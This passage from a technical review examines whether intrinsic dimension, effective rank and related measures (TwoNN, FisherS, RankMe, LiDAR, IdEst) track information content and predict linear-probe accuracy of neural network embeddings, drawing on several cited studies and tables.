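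The number of bits at a fixed precision can nevertheless rise from layer to layer. The thin strip from the previous section measures 1 by 0.001. At a precision of 0.01, it has 100 distinguishable positions, or 6.6 bits. After a layer stretches it into a square, it has 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The inequality still holds, because the exact vector already contained the position across the strip. But a later layer with limited precision could use that position only after the stretch. A rise in estimated ID may therefore mean that more of the information has become accessible, which is the best argument for reading the rise as a gain.

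Measuring mutual information inside networks has the same problem of scale. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs, the exact mutual information between the input and a layer is typically infinite, so researchers often sort the layer's values into bins. According to the *Lecture notes*, Goldfeld and colleagues clarified in 2018 that these estimates can reflect how the points cluster rather than a loss of information.

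### Noise raises the dimension and lowers the information

Take an embedding that varies along one direction with variance 1, and add independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of its 512 coordinates. The true ID jumps from 1 to 512. The information about the original signal, which was unlimited, becomes

$$I=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

or 3.3 bits for a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and 1.8 bits for 0.3.

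Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, tested both effects on simulated data. They drew two sets of four hidden variables that shared exactly 2 bits of mutual information, and passed each set through a fixed random network to get 500 coordinates. On 16,384 points without noise, the MLE and TwoNN recovered the four dimensions. When the coordinates were noisy, both estimates rose towards 500, while the mutual information between the two sets of coordinates fell.

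Their own method estimates dimension from the information that two views share. A neural network compresses each view to $k$ numbers and estimates how many bits the compressed versions have in common. The estimate rises with $k$ and then levels off, and the $k$ at which it levels off is the dimension. Noise lowered the plateau, but it still began at four. On videos of pendulums, with past frames as one view and future frames as the other, a one-step version found two dimensions for a single pendulum and four for a double one, as physics predicts. The method needs two views with separate noise, so it measures only what the views share, not everything in one set of embeddings.

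Gulati and colleagues also set dimension and information separately in these simulations, holding the total at 2 bits while changing the number of hidden variables. By their formula, one pair of variables with a correlation of 0.97 shares 2 bits, and so do four pairs with a correlation of 0.71 each. The correct dimension estimate is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the estimate alone does not show how many bits the variables share.

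The training objective can also add dimensions. Contrastive training often scores a pair of embeddings by their inner product. Gulati and colleagues' networks, trained with that score, spread a one-dimensional variable with eight clusters over about seven linear directions. When a small network did the scoring instead, the variable took up about one direction, although the data and the information in them were the same. The contrastive location encoders also compare embeddings by inner products, so part of their linear dimension may come from the objective.

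In theory, a higher dimension means more information only up to a point. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) considers networks that embed two kinds of data, such as images and captions. It shows that, under its assumptions, all ideal representations have the same ID, which is the dimension of what the two kinds of data share. If the shared part has two dimensions, embeddings with an ID of one cannot hold all of it, and embeddings with an ID above two contain extra randomness that keeps the two embeddings in a pair from matching.

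A trained network usually adds no noise of its own, but it can pass on noise from its input, such as the grain in a photograph. An embedding that preserves the grain holds more bits about the image file than one that discards it, but no more information about the scene.

### Surprisal in language models

Most experiments on ID and information use language models, because information in bits can be computed directly from the probabilities these models output. The surprisal of a token is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token before seeing it. The average surprisal over a text is the number of bits per token needed to encode the text with that model.

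*Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, 2023) compared the average surprisal of more than two dozen text collections with their ID in three OPT models. The study used the last token's vector from up to 50,000 sequences per collection and took the highest ID estimate across layers. When ID was estimated with ESS, collections with higher surprisal tended to have a higher ID. The rank correlation was 0.66 in the smallest model, 0.49 in the middle one and 0.51 in the largest.

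The result depends on the estimator. Of the twelve that Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni tried, three gave no sensible values. The neighbour methods predicted surprisal best, and FisherS and a principal component count predicted it worst. When they scrambled the word order of a Wikipedia collection, or consistently swapped each token for another, surprisal rose. The intrinsic dimension also rose according to nearly all the neighbour methods, but FisherS gave the same value as for the original text. They suggest that FisherS underestimates the dimension because language model vectors are unevenly distributed.

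In the largest model, the number of different tokens in a collection also correlated with the ID, at 0.50. This was almost as strong as the correlation between surprisal and the ID, but the number of different tokens had no positive correlation with surprisal. The ID therefore reflects at least one property of the text besides its coding length.

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, estimated a separate intrinsic dimension (ID) for each prompt, using the vectors of all 1,024 of its tokens rather than one vector from each of many texts. Across 2,244 prompts and four models, prompts with higher surprisal had a higher ID, starting from the early layers.

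| Points | Estimator | Rank correlation with surprisal | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last tokens of many texts, one model | ESS | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Last tokens of many texts, one model | TwoNN | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Last tokens of many texts, several models | Gride, distant neighbours | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| All tokens of one prompt, one model | TwoNN | 0.69 | below 0.01 |
| All tokens of one prompt, one model | Gride, 8th and 4th neighbours | 0.73 | below 0.01 |

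The negative value comes from the 2024 study of the abstraction phase, which pooled texts and models. Pooling them mixes two different comparisons, because a harder text can raise both surprisal and ID, while a better model can lower surprisal and raise ID.

Scrambled text also gives conflicting results. Scrambling raised the ID in the 2023 study and within single prompts, but lowered it in the 2024 study. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of points, since last tokens from unrelated texts have little in common. This doesn't explain why the 2023 and 2024 studies disagree, because both used last tokens. The two studies used different estimators and text lengths, either of which might be the cause.

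For the link within a prompt, Viswanathan and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A linear map turns the model's last vectors into scores for every token in the vocabulary, and the ID barely changes in that step (the correlation is 0.98). A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In a simplified case where every distribution over $D$ possible tokens is equally likely, the average entropy of the prediction is

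$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1D\approx\ln D-0.42.$$

Doubling $D$ adds about 0.69 nats, or one bit, to the entropy. So even here, entropy grows with the logarithm of the dimension, whereas in the relation that Gong and colleagues cite, it grows in proportion to the dimension. For the real scores in the Llama model, the correlation between log ID and entropy was 0.6. A proof for realistic cases remains open.

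This entropy is also the wrong kind for the claim, because it measures how uncertain the model remains about the next token after reading the context. For a well-calibrated model, the average surprisal is roughly the entropy of the next token minus the information the embedding holds about it. Among texts with equally varied tokens, a higher average surprisal therefore means the embedding holds less information about what comes next. The positive correlation between ID and surprisal counts against reading a high ID as a sign of an informative embedding.

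The average ID also rose when Viswanathan and colleagues replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in Wikipedia passages with random ones. It was already higher at 10%, kept rising as they replaced more words, and mostly levelled off at around 40% to 60%. Random words do carry more bits in Shannon's sense, because they are harder to predict, but few users of an embedding want that extra information.

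(The eigenvalue entropy that Schulte and Rügamer matched to the layer curves is a different quantity again.)

### Capacity as the number of separable classes

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) measures capacity in classes rather than bits. It treats each class as a cloud of points, such as a network's responses to one dog seen from many angles. Suppose $P$ clouds lie in a space of $N$ coordinates and each is randomly labeled plus or minus. The manifold capacity is the largest ratio $P/N$ at which a single flat boundary can almost always separate the plus clouds from the minus clouds. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) interprets this capacity as the number of classes that a representation can store for a linear readout.

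If each class is a single point, the capacity is 2. At the other extreme, each class fills an entire flat subspace of $D$ dimensions. A boundary with the whole subspace on one side must run parallel to all $D$ of its directions. With $P$ classes, that uses up $PD$ directions and leaves $N-PD$, in which the boundary has to separate $P$ points. Setting $P=2(N-PD)$ gives

$$\frac{P}{N}=\frac{2}{1+2D}.$$

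| Directions that each class fills | Capacity $P/N$ | Classes in 512 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 341 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 49 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 10 |

Real classes have a limited size, so their capacity lies between that of points and that of full subspaces. Chung and colleagues showed that capacity rises as the effective radius or effective dimension of the classes shrinks. The change from point-like to subspace-like capacity happens when the radius, measured relative to the distance of the class centre from the origin, is about $1/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the dimension. A class that varies in 100 directions is therefore nearly as easy to separate as a point if its relative radius is well below 0.1.

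High capacity in this sense goes with a low dimension within each class, the opposite of the usual reading of a high ID. The dimension $D$ counts the linear directions that a class spans, so it is not the same as the class's ID. A class whose points formed the loop in sixteen coordinates would have an ID of 1 and a $D$ of 16. Capacity does benefit from more directions between classes. The theory assumes that the class centres point in random directions across all $N$ coordinates, and confining them to fewer dimensions would lower the number of classes that fit.

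A single ID for the whole dataset mixes the structure within classes with the structure between them. With hundreds of images per class, a neighbour method mostly measures the structure within classes, while FisherS on tight classes mostly reflects how many classes there are. Neighbour methods also don't measure the size of the classes. If training shrank every class to half its radius, the capacity would rise, but TwoNN would return the same value because it uses only ratios of distances.

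## Does intrinsic dimension predict how well an embedding performs?

Intrinsic dimension (ID) predicts accuracy within some groups of models, but the direction of the relationship differs between groups. Large pretrained image models tend to be more accurate when their estimated ID is lower. Accuracy tends to increase with the FisherS estimate of ID among pretrained location encoders, and with effective rank among networks trained by the same self-supervised method.

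Most of these studies measure accuracy with a linear probe, which is a single linear classifier trained on a frozen network's embeddings of a labelled dataset. Its accuracy on new inputs shows how easily a simple model can use the embeddings. A probe needs labels and can take hours for a large network, so a faster substitute that needs no labels would be valuable.

### Evidence that a lower dimension is better

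Ansuini and colleagues found that TwoNN estimates rose and then fell through the layers of 14 image classifiers. They also found that classifiers with a lower estimated ID in the last hidden layer classified new images more accurately. All 14 were trained on labeled images, and 13 were VGG or ResNet models.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, start from a result by Bahri and colleagues about networks that fit their training data perfectly. If $N$ training points lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold, a new point is typically about $N^{-1/d}$ away from the nearest of them. The network gives the right answer at that training point. Over the short distance to the new point, its answer can drift by at most its Lipschitz constant $K_f$ times the distance, and the correct answer can drift by at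 most $K_{\mathcal F}$ times the distance. If $K_L$ limits how fast the loss grows with the error, the test loss is at most of the order

$$K_L\,\max(K_f,K_{\mathcal F})\,N^{-1/d}.$$

With a million training points, the last factor is 0.25 for $d=10$ and 0.50 for $d=20$. Halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data, or about a thousand times as much for $d=10$ and a million times as much for $d=20$.

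Konz and Mazurowski tested the relation on eleven image datasets, seven of them medical. They trained six convolutional networks on each dataset using training sets of 500 to 1,750 images, 396 combinations in all, and estimated each dataset's dimension with the MLE. Within both the natural and the medical datasets, test loss typically rose with dimension, but it rose much more steeply for the medical ones. Networks also did worse on a medical dataset than on a natural one of the same size and similar dimension.

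They attribute this gap at least partly to $K_{\mathcal F}$, which they call label sharpness. It is high when very similar images have different labels, such as two scans that differ only by a small tumour. They measured about $2.5\times10^{-4}$ for medical datasets and $1\times10^{-4}$ for natural ones. With 1,750 images, going from ten dimensions to twenty raises $N^{-1/d}$ by 45%, while the difference in sharpness raises the bound by 150%. So even in this theory, dimension is not the largest influence on the loss.

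These experiments compare datasets, whereas a developer wants to compare embeddings of the same dataset. Konz and Mazurowski derive a similar law for the dimension of a network's learned representations, and Mordacq and colleagues use it to justify their tree-based measure, IdEst. The law supports predictions about linear probes less well than it appears to, because it assumes a perfect fit to the training labels, which a linear classifier on ImageNet does not achieve. The version that Mordacq and colleagues use also leaves out label sharpness, which increases when an embedding squeezes two classes together.

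Their evidence is broader than the theory. They tested 33 pretrained models (31 in their published list), including self-supervised models such as DINOv2 and models such as CLIP that learned to match images with text. On four datasets, the rank correlation between estimated ID and linear-probe accuracy was around −0.8. On ImageNet alone it was −0.74, and Kendall's $\tau$, which compares models in pairs, was −0.55, so the model with the lower estimate was the more accurate one in about 78% of pairs.

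The ID estimated on ImageNet also predicted accuracy on other datasets, including two large collections of plant and animal photographs. Models that learned from text fit the trend least well. Computing IdEst took 2 minutes for a ResNet-50 and 13 minutes for the largest DINOv2 model, compared with 65 and 323 minutes for a linear probe.

### Evidence that a higher effective rank is better

The argument for a high effective rank starts from what a linear classifier cannot do. Garrido and colleagues point out that multiplying a matrix of embeddings by a matrix of weights cannot raise its rank. If the embeddings $Z$ have rank $R$ and the labels form a matrix $Y$ with singular values $\sigma_r(Y)$, the squared error of the best linear prediction is at least about

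$$\sum_{r>R}\sigma_r^2(Y).$$

If a matrix of labels has one column of zeros and ones for each of 1,000 equally common classes, all its singular values are equal. Embeddings of rank 100 then leave at least 90% of the squared error. Classification can succeed at a lower rank than an accurate fit requires, because the right class only has to score higher than the others. Raising the rank above the number of classes brings no further benefit.

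Garrido and colleagues tested this on 110 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with five self-supervised methods. These methods train a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image, and differ in how they prevent it from giving the same output for every image. During training, the network has an extra part, the projector, which developers later discard. RankMe, the effective rank of the projector's output, predicted the accuracy of a probe on the network without the projector.

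Within each method, a higher effective rank generally went with higher accuracy, on ImageNet and on other datasets. But some networks with a full-rank output did poorly, and on a dataset of car photographs, one method was most accurate at a rank below its highest. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advise against using RankMe to compare networks trained by different methods.

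Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, object that effective rank counts useless directions along with useful ones. A linear map can change the spread of the embeddings arbitrarily, and a random network can have a high effective rank. They found a mismatch between effective rank and accuracy in I-JEPA, a method that hides parts of an image and trains the network to predict their embeddings. Effective rank rose early in training and then fell quickly, and accuracy peaked far from the highest rank.

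Their alternative, LiDAR, treats each image as a class of its own and makes many altered copies of it. It computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma_b$ for the differences between images and another, $\Sigma_w$, for the differences between copies of the same image. LiDAR is the effective rank of

$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}.$$

A direction counts for little if the copies of one image vary along it as much as different images do.

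The gap between the two measures can be large. These are Kendall's $\tau$ between each measure and ImageNet probe accuracy, across runs of one method with different training settings. Data2vec is another method that hides part of the input.

| Training method | RankMe | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.81 |

RankMe's correlation with accuracy rose to 0.75 for I-JEPA and 0.58 for SimCLR when Thilak and colleagues computed it on altered images like those used in training, so some of its weakness comes from the choice of inputs. Computing LiDAR requires knowing how the training method altered the images, and for VICReg, LiDAR correlated negatively with accuracy when computed on the projector's large output. Thilak and colleagues warn that rank and performance are "not necessarily causally linked".

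### Opposite signs in the Earth embeddings

Rao and colleagues found both positive and negative correlations between ID and accuracy in their study of location encoders. They trained small networks on frozen embeddings to predict quantities such as air temperature, elevation and population density, and to classify places by country and habitat type. Encoders whose frozen embeddings had a higher ID, estimated with FisherS, gave more accurate predictions. But the ID of each small network's last hidden layer, estimated with TwoNN, had a strong negative correlation with accuracy. The TwoNN measurement can't replace labels, because the small network must first be trained on them.

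The study's main comparison includes only seven pretrained location encoders, and with seven models a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The study shows the positive and negative trends as scatter plots, without a correlation coefficient or a stated number of models.

The positive result is also specific to FisherS. The MLE ranks the same seven encoders in a nearly unrelated order, so it can't predict accuracy as well. The true ID can't explain the result either, since it is at most 2 for every encoder. FisherS responds to how finely the embeddings fold, and a finely folded embedding can help a small network tell nearby places apart.

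In another experiment, Rao and colleagues trained four location encoders from scratch on labelled data, for tasks that combine photographs with locations. FisherS now correlated negatively with accuracy. With four models, a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, occurs by chance one time in twelve.

Across the three versions of SatCLIP that Rao and colleagues trained, adding radar images and other map layers to the training data raised both the model's FisherS value and its accuracy on temperature, elevation and population. The change to the training data was controlled, but it doesn't show that the higher dimension caused the higher accuracy, because the extra layers may have raised each separately. One of those layers was terrain height, which is nearly the same as the elevation that the small network had to predict.

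### FisherS on untrained networks

In *Quasi-orthogonality and intrinsic dimensions as measures of learning and generalisation* (2022), Zhou, Gorban and colleagues asked whether the geometry of a network before training predicts its accuracy afterwards. They used half of the 15,625 designs in NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark that records how accurate each design becomes after a fixed training schedule. They gave each design random weights 50 times and estimated the intrinsic dimension of its 64-number representations of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They averaged the estimates for each design and compared the average with the design's recorded accuracy.

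Designs with a FisherS value of 2 or less were mostly accurate after training, while those at 3 or more included the poor performers. Choosing a low value helped avoid bad designs but did not identify the best ones. On the same networks, the reverse was true of the distance-based estimators (MLE, MOM and TwoNN), for which designs with higher values were safer.

Zhou and colleagues read these patterns from scatter plots. For the MLE, MOM and TwoNN, parts of the plots showed signs of a linear relationship between the estimate and accuracy. Each estimate used only 128 images. A FisherS value between 1 and 2 often means that only one or two principal components passed the cutoff, so the measure may pick out designs whose random features have one dominant direction. Zhou and colleagues measured untrained networks, so the result concerns the choice of a design.

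The evidence so far rests on very different numbers of models.

| Study | Models compared | Measure | Better accuracy goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | 14 classifiers | TwoNN, last hidden layer | lower |
| Konz and Mazurowski | 396 combinations of network, dataset and training size | MLE, dataset | lower |
| Mordacq and colleagues | 33 pretrained models | tree method, frozen embeddings | lower |
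| Garrido and colleagues | 110 networks, five methods | effective rank | higher, within a method |
| Rao and colleagues, frozen encoders | not stated, seven in the main comparison | FisherS | higher |
| Rao and colleagues, trained task network | not stated | TwoNN, last hidden layer | lower |
| Rao and colleagues, encoders trained with labels | 4 | FisherS | lower |
| Rao and colleagues, added input types | 3 | FisherS | higher |
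| Zhou and colleagues | about 7,800 untrained designs | FisherS | lower |

### Do the measures describe different things?

Distinguishing effective rank from ID resolves part of the conflict. Across the pretrained models that Mordacq and colleagues studied, the rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.74 for ID and 0.49 for effective rank. They also followed a DINO network through training, and its estimated ID fell while its effective rank rose. An embedding can have a low ID and a high effective rank, as the loop in sixteen coordinates does, and that combination may be best for a linear probe.

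FisherS behaves partly like a linear measure, which may be why it agrees with effective rank on frozen embeddings. This linear behavior does not explain why FisherS changes sign when the encoders learn from labels.

The difference between frozen embeddings and task-trained layers could account for that. A pretrained encoder has to serve tasks that nobody has chosen yet, so discarding variation is risky, while a network trained for one task can safely discard whatever doesn't help with it. This fits the Earth study, but it can't be the general rule, since Mordacq and colleagues also measured frozen embeddings and found that lower intrinsic dimension was better. The results may differ because photographs vary in lighting, background and camera angle, much of which no classifier needs, while a location encoder starts from two numbers and has little to discard.

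### Collapse at the low end

The relationship between intrinsic dimension (ID) and performance can't have the same direction over the whole range, because embeddings with the lowest IDs are useless. Self-supervised networks can undergo dimensional collapse, in which their outputs shrink into a few dimensions or, in the worst case, a single point. If every photograph has the same embedding, the ID is zero and a classifier can only guess.

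The bound from learning theory would suggest the opposite, since with a million training points, $N^{-1/d}$ falls to 0.001 at $d=2$ and 0.000001 at $d=1$. But the bound doesn't apply to a collapsed embedding, because it assumes that the labels are a smooth function of position. If a cat and a truck share a position, no function of position can label both correctly. So a low dimension helps only if the embedding still separates the classes, which can't be determined from the ID alone.

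The IdEst rule picks the model with the lowest estimate, so it would choose a model whose embeddings had collapsed onto a line. Mordacq and colleagues found the measure less informative during roughly the first ten passes through the training data, when the embeddings were still highly constrained. Their pretrained models had all trained successfully, so none had collapsed, and among such models a lower estimate can be better.

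RankMe has the opposite weakness. It detects linear collapse well, but noise or a training objective that spreads the embeddings can raise its value without improving the embeddings. Performance should therefore correlate positively with rank among networks where collapse is the main problem, but may not correlate with it among networks that have avoided collapse.

### Model size and training

The pretrained models that Mordacq and colleagues compared differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in intrinsic dimension. On ImageNet, every model above 85% accuracy is a large vision transformer or bigger, and every model below 75% is a ResNet-50 or a small transformer. Within the DINOv2 family, accuracy rises from 80.4% for the smallest model to 86.2% for the largest. The newer families also trained on far more images than the older ones.

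If larger models or longer training lower the ID for reasons unrelated to accuracy, the ID would correlate with accuracy without predicting it any better than model size does. Measuring the correlation with model size and training data held fixed would test this, but Mordacq and colleagues do not report this. I-JEPA is an exception to the pattern that larger models are more accurate, since its very large network reaches only 75.8%.

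Comparing one network at different points in training keeps its size constant. For VICReg, DINO and I-JEPA, the estimated intrinsic dimension fell as the probe's accuracy rose. But almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with accuracy.

Konz and Mazurowski trained the same six network designs on every dataset, so model size does not confound comparisons across datasets, but differences in task difficulty do.

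### Raising the dimension during training

Only an experiment that changes the dimension can show whether the dimension matters. Huang, Campello and colleagues (2024), in *LDReg*, come closest. They added a term to the training objective that rewards a high local ID:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SSL}}-\beta\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ln \hat d_i.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{SSL}}$ is the usual self-supervised objective, $\hat d_i$ is the MOM estimate around image $i$ from its 64 nearest neighbours in the batch, and $\beta$ is a small weight. The logarithm follows from their theory of distances between neighbourhoods, in which a change from dimension 2 to 4 is as large as one from 20 to 40. Because of the logarithm, the objective raises the geometric mean of the local values, whereas most MLE studies report the harmonic mean.

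They trained five pairs of networks on ImageNet, with and without the extra term. SimCLR pushes the embeddings of different images apart, BYOL trains one network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, and MAE reconstructs hidden parts of an image.

| Method and network | Probe accuracy (%) | Effective rank | Mean local ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 64.3 → 64.8 | 470 → 530 | 18.8 → 20.0 |
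| SimCLR, tuned, ResNet-50 | 67.2 → 67.5 | 526 → 562 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 67.6 → 68.5 | 584 → 594 | 15.9 → 22.3 |
| SimCLR, ViT-B | 72.9 → 73.0 | 284 → 326 | 13.3 → 13.7 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 57.0 → 57.6 | 86 → 154 | 25.8 → 29.8 |

Accuracy rose in all five cases, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The largest gain came with BYOL, where the local ID rose most. The gains are small, and the results give one accuracy per setting, with no measure of variation between repeated runs. The gains were larger for a SimCLR network trained ten times as long. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 69.8% on ImageNet and from 35.3% to 41.6% on a car photograph dataset. After the shorter training, accuracy on one of the six other datasets fell by 0.6 points.

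The same table shows why correlations across models can mislead. Across the five networks without the extra term, the rank correlation between local ID and accuracy is −0.9. MAE has the highest local ID and the lowest accuracy, and the SimCLR transformer has the lowest local ID and the highest accuracy. Someone comparing these networks would conclude that a lower dimension is better, although raising each network's dimension improved that network. Effective rank has a correlation of 0.4 with accuracy across the same five networks. Both signs match what Mordacq and colleagues found in their larger collection. With five networks, a rank correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction arises by chance about one time in twelve.

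The experiment does not isolate the effect of local dimension, because the effective rank also rose in every pair. The rank may have risen because raising the dimension of a 64-image neighbourhood spreads out nearly the whole batch. If the 2,048 images in a batch filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the 64 nearest neighbours of the centre would extend to $(64/2048)^{1/20}=84\%$ of the ball's radius. The gains may therefore come from preventing linear collapse, as the argument for RankMe would predict. Training networks to have a higher local ID at a fixed effective rank would separate the two explanations.

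Huang and colleagues also found that effective rank predicts accuracy poorly across methods. SimCLR with the extra term and tuned SimCLR without it both have an effective rank of about 530, but their accuracies are 64.8% and 67.2%.

Their training curves conflict with those of Mordacq and colleagues. The mean local ID tended to rise during training, with a slight fall near the end for SimCLR and BYOL, while IdEst fell. The studies used different training methods and different estimators, and either difference could explain the conflict. Running both estimators on the same saved networks would show which one does.

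### Choosing training settings without labels

These measures are most useful in practice for choosing between runs of the same method with different settings, such as the learning rate. This requires no labels, and the network's size stays the same. In tests by Garrido and colleagues on VICReg, SimCLR and DINO, the run with the highest RankMe had an ImageNet accuracy less than half a percentage point below the best, on average. They varied one setting at a time and kept the others at good values. Thilak and colleagues call this test somewhat contrived because the fixed settings were already highly tuned.

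The losses are larger when the settings vary more widely. Mordacq and colleagues trained about fifteen networks for each of four combinations of method and architecture, then used each measure to pick one network from the whole pool.

| Method and network | Worst to best run (%) | IdEst's choice | RankMe's choice | LiDAR's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5–69.1 | 65.5 | 69.1 | 65.0 |
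| DINO, ViT-S | 48.4–69.1 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| I-JEPA, ViT-B | 49.0–66.5 | 66.4 | 61.9 | 63.4 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9–68.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Average loss | | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 3.0 points |

All three measures avoided the worst runs, but a loss of two or three points exceeds the gain from many training improvements. No measure was best in every case. RankMe selected the best VICReg run, which is unsurprising because VICReg's objective directly rewards a high effective rank. IdEst was almost perfect on I-JEPA, but when only VICReg's learning rate varied, the run it selected scored 62.3%, just above the worst at 62.2%.

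The best run on ImageNet is not always the best on other datasets. In the VICReg pool, the run selected with IdEst averaged 65.0% on other image datasets, compared with 62.9% for the run that would have been selected with ImageNet labels. Some of the loss in the table therefore matters only if ImageNet is the target.

Thilak and colleagues found that selecting runs by RankMe lost much more accuracy for methods that hide part of the input. The best I-JEPA run in their grid reached 70.6%, while the run selected by RankMe reached 56.8% and the one selected by LiDAR reached 67.9%. Computing RankMe on altered images also led to the 67.9% run. For data2vec, the best run reached 60.4%, the one selected by RankMe 48.7% and the one selected by LiDAR 59.4%.

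A high correlation with accuracy doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked run is a good one. When Thilak and colleagues chose 20 sets of I-JEPA settings at random, RankMe had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.83 with accuracy, far higher than in their grid. Yet the run it ranked highest reached only 53.4% accuracy, while the best reached 69.0%. The correlation depends on all the runs, including the many poor ones that are easy to tell apart, but a developer keeps only the top-ranked run.
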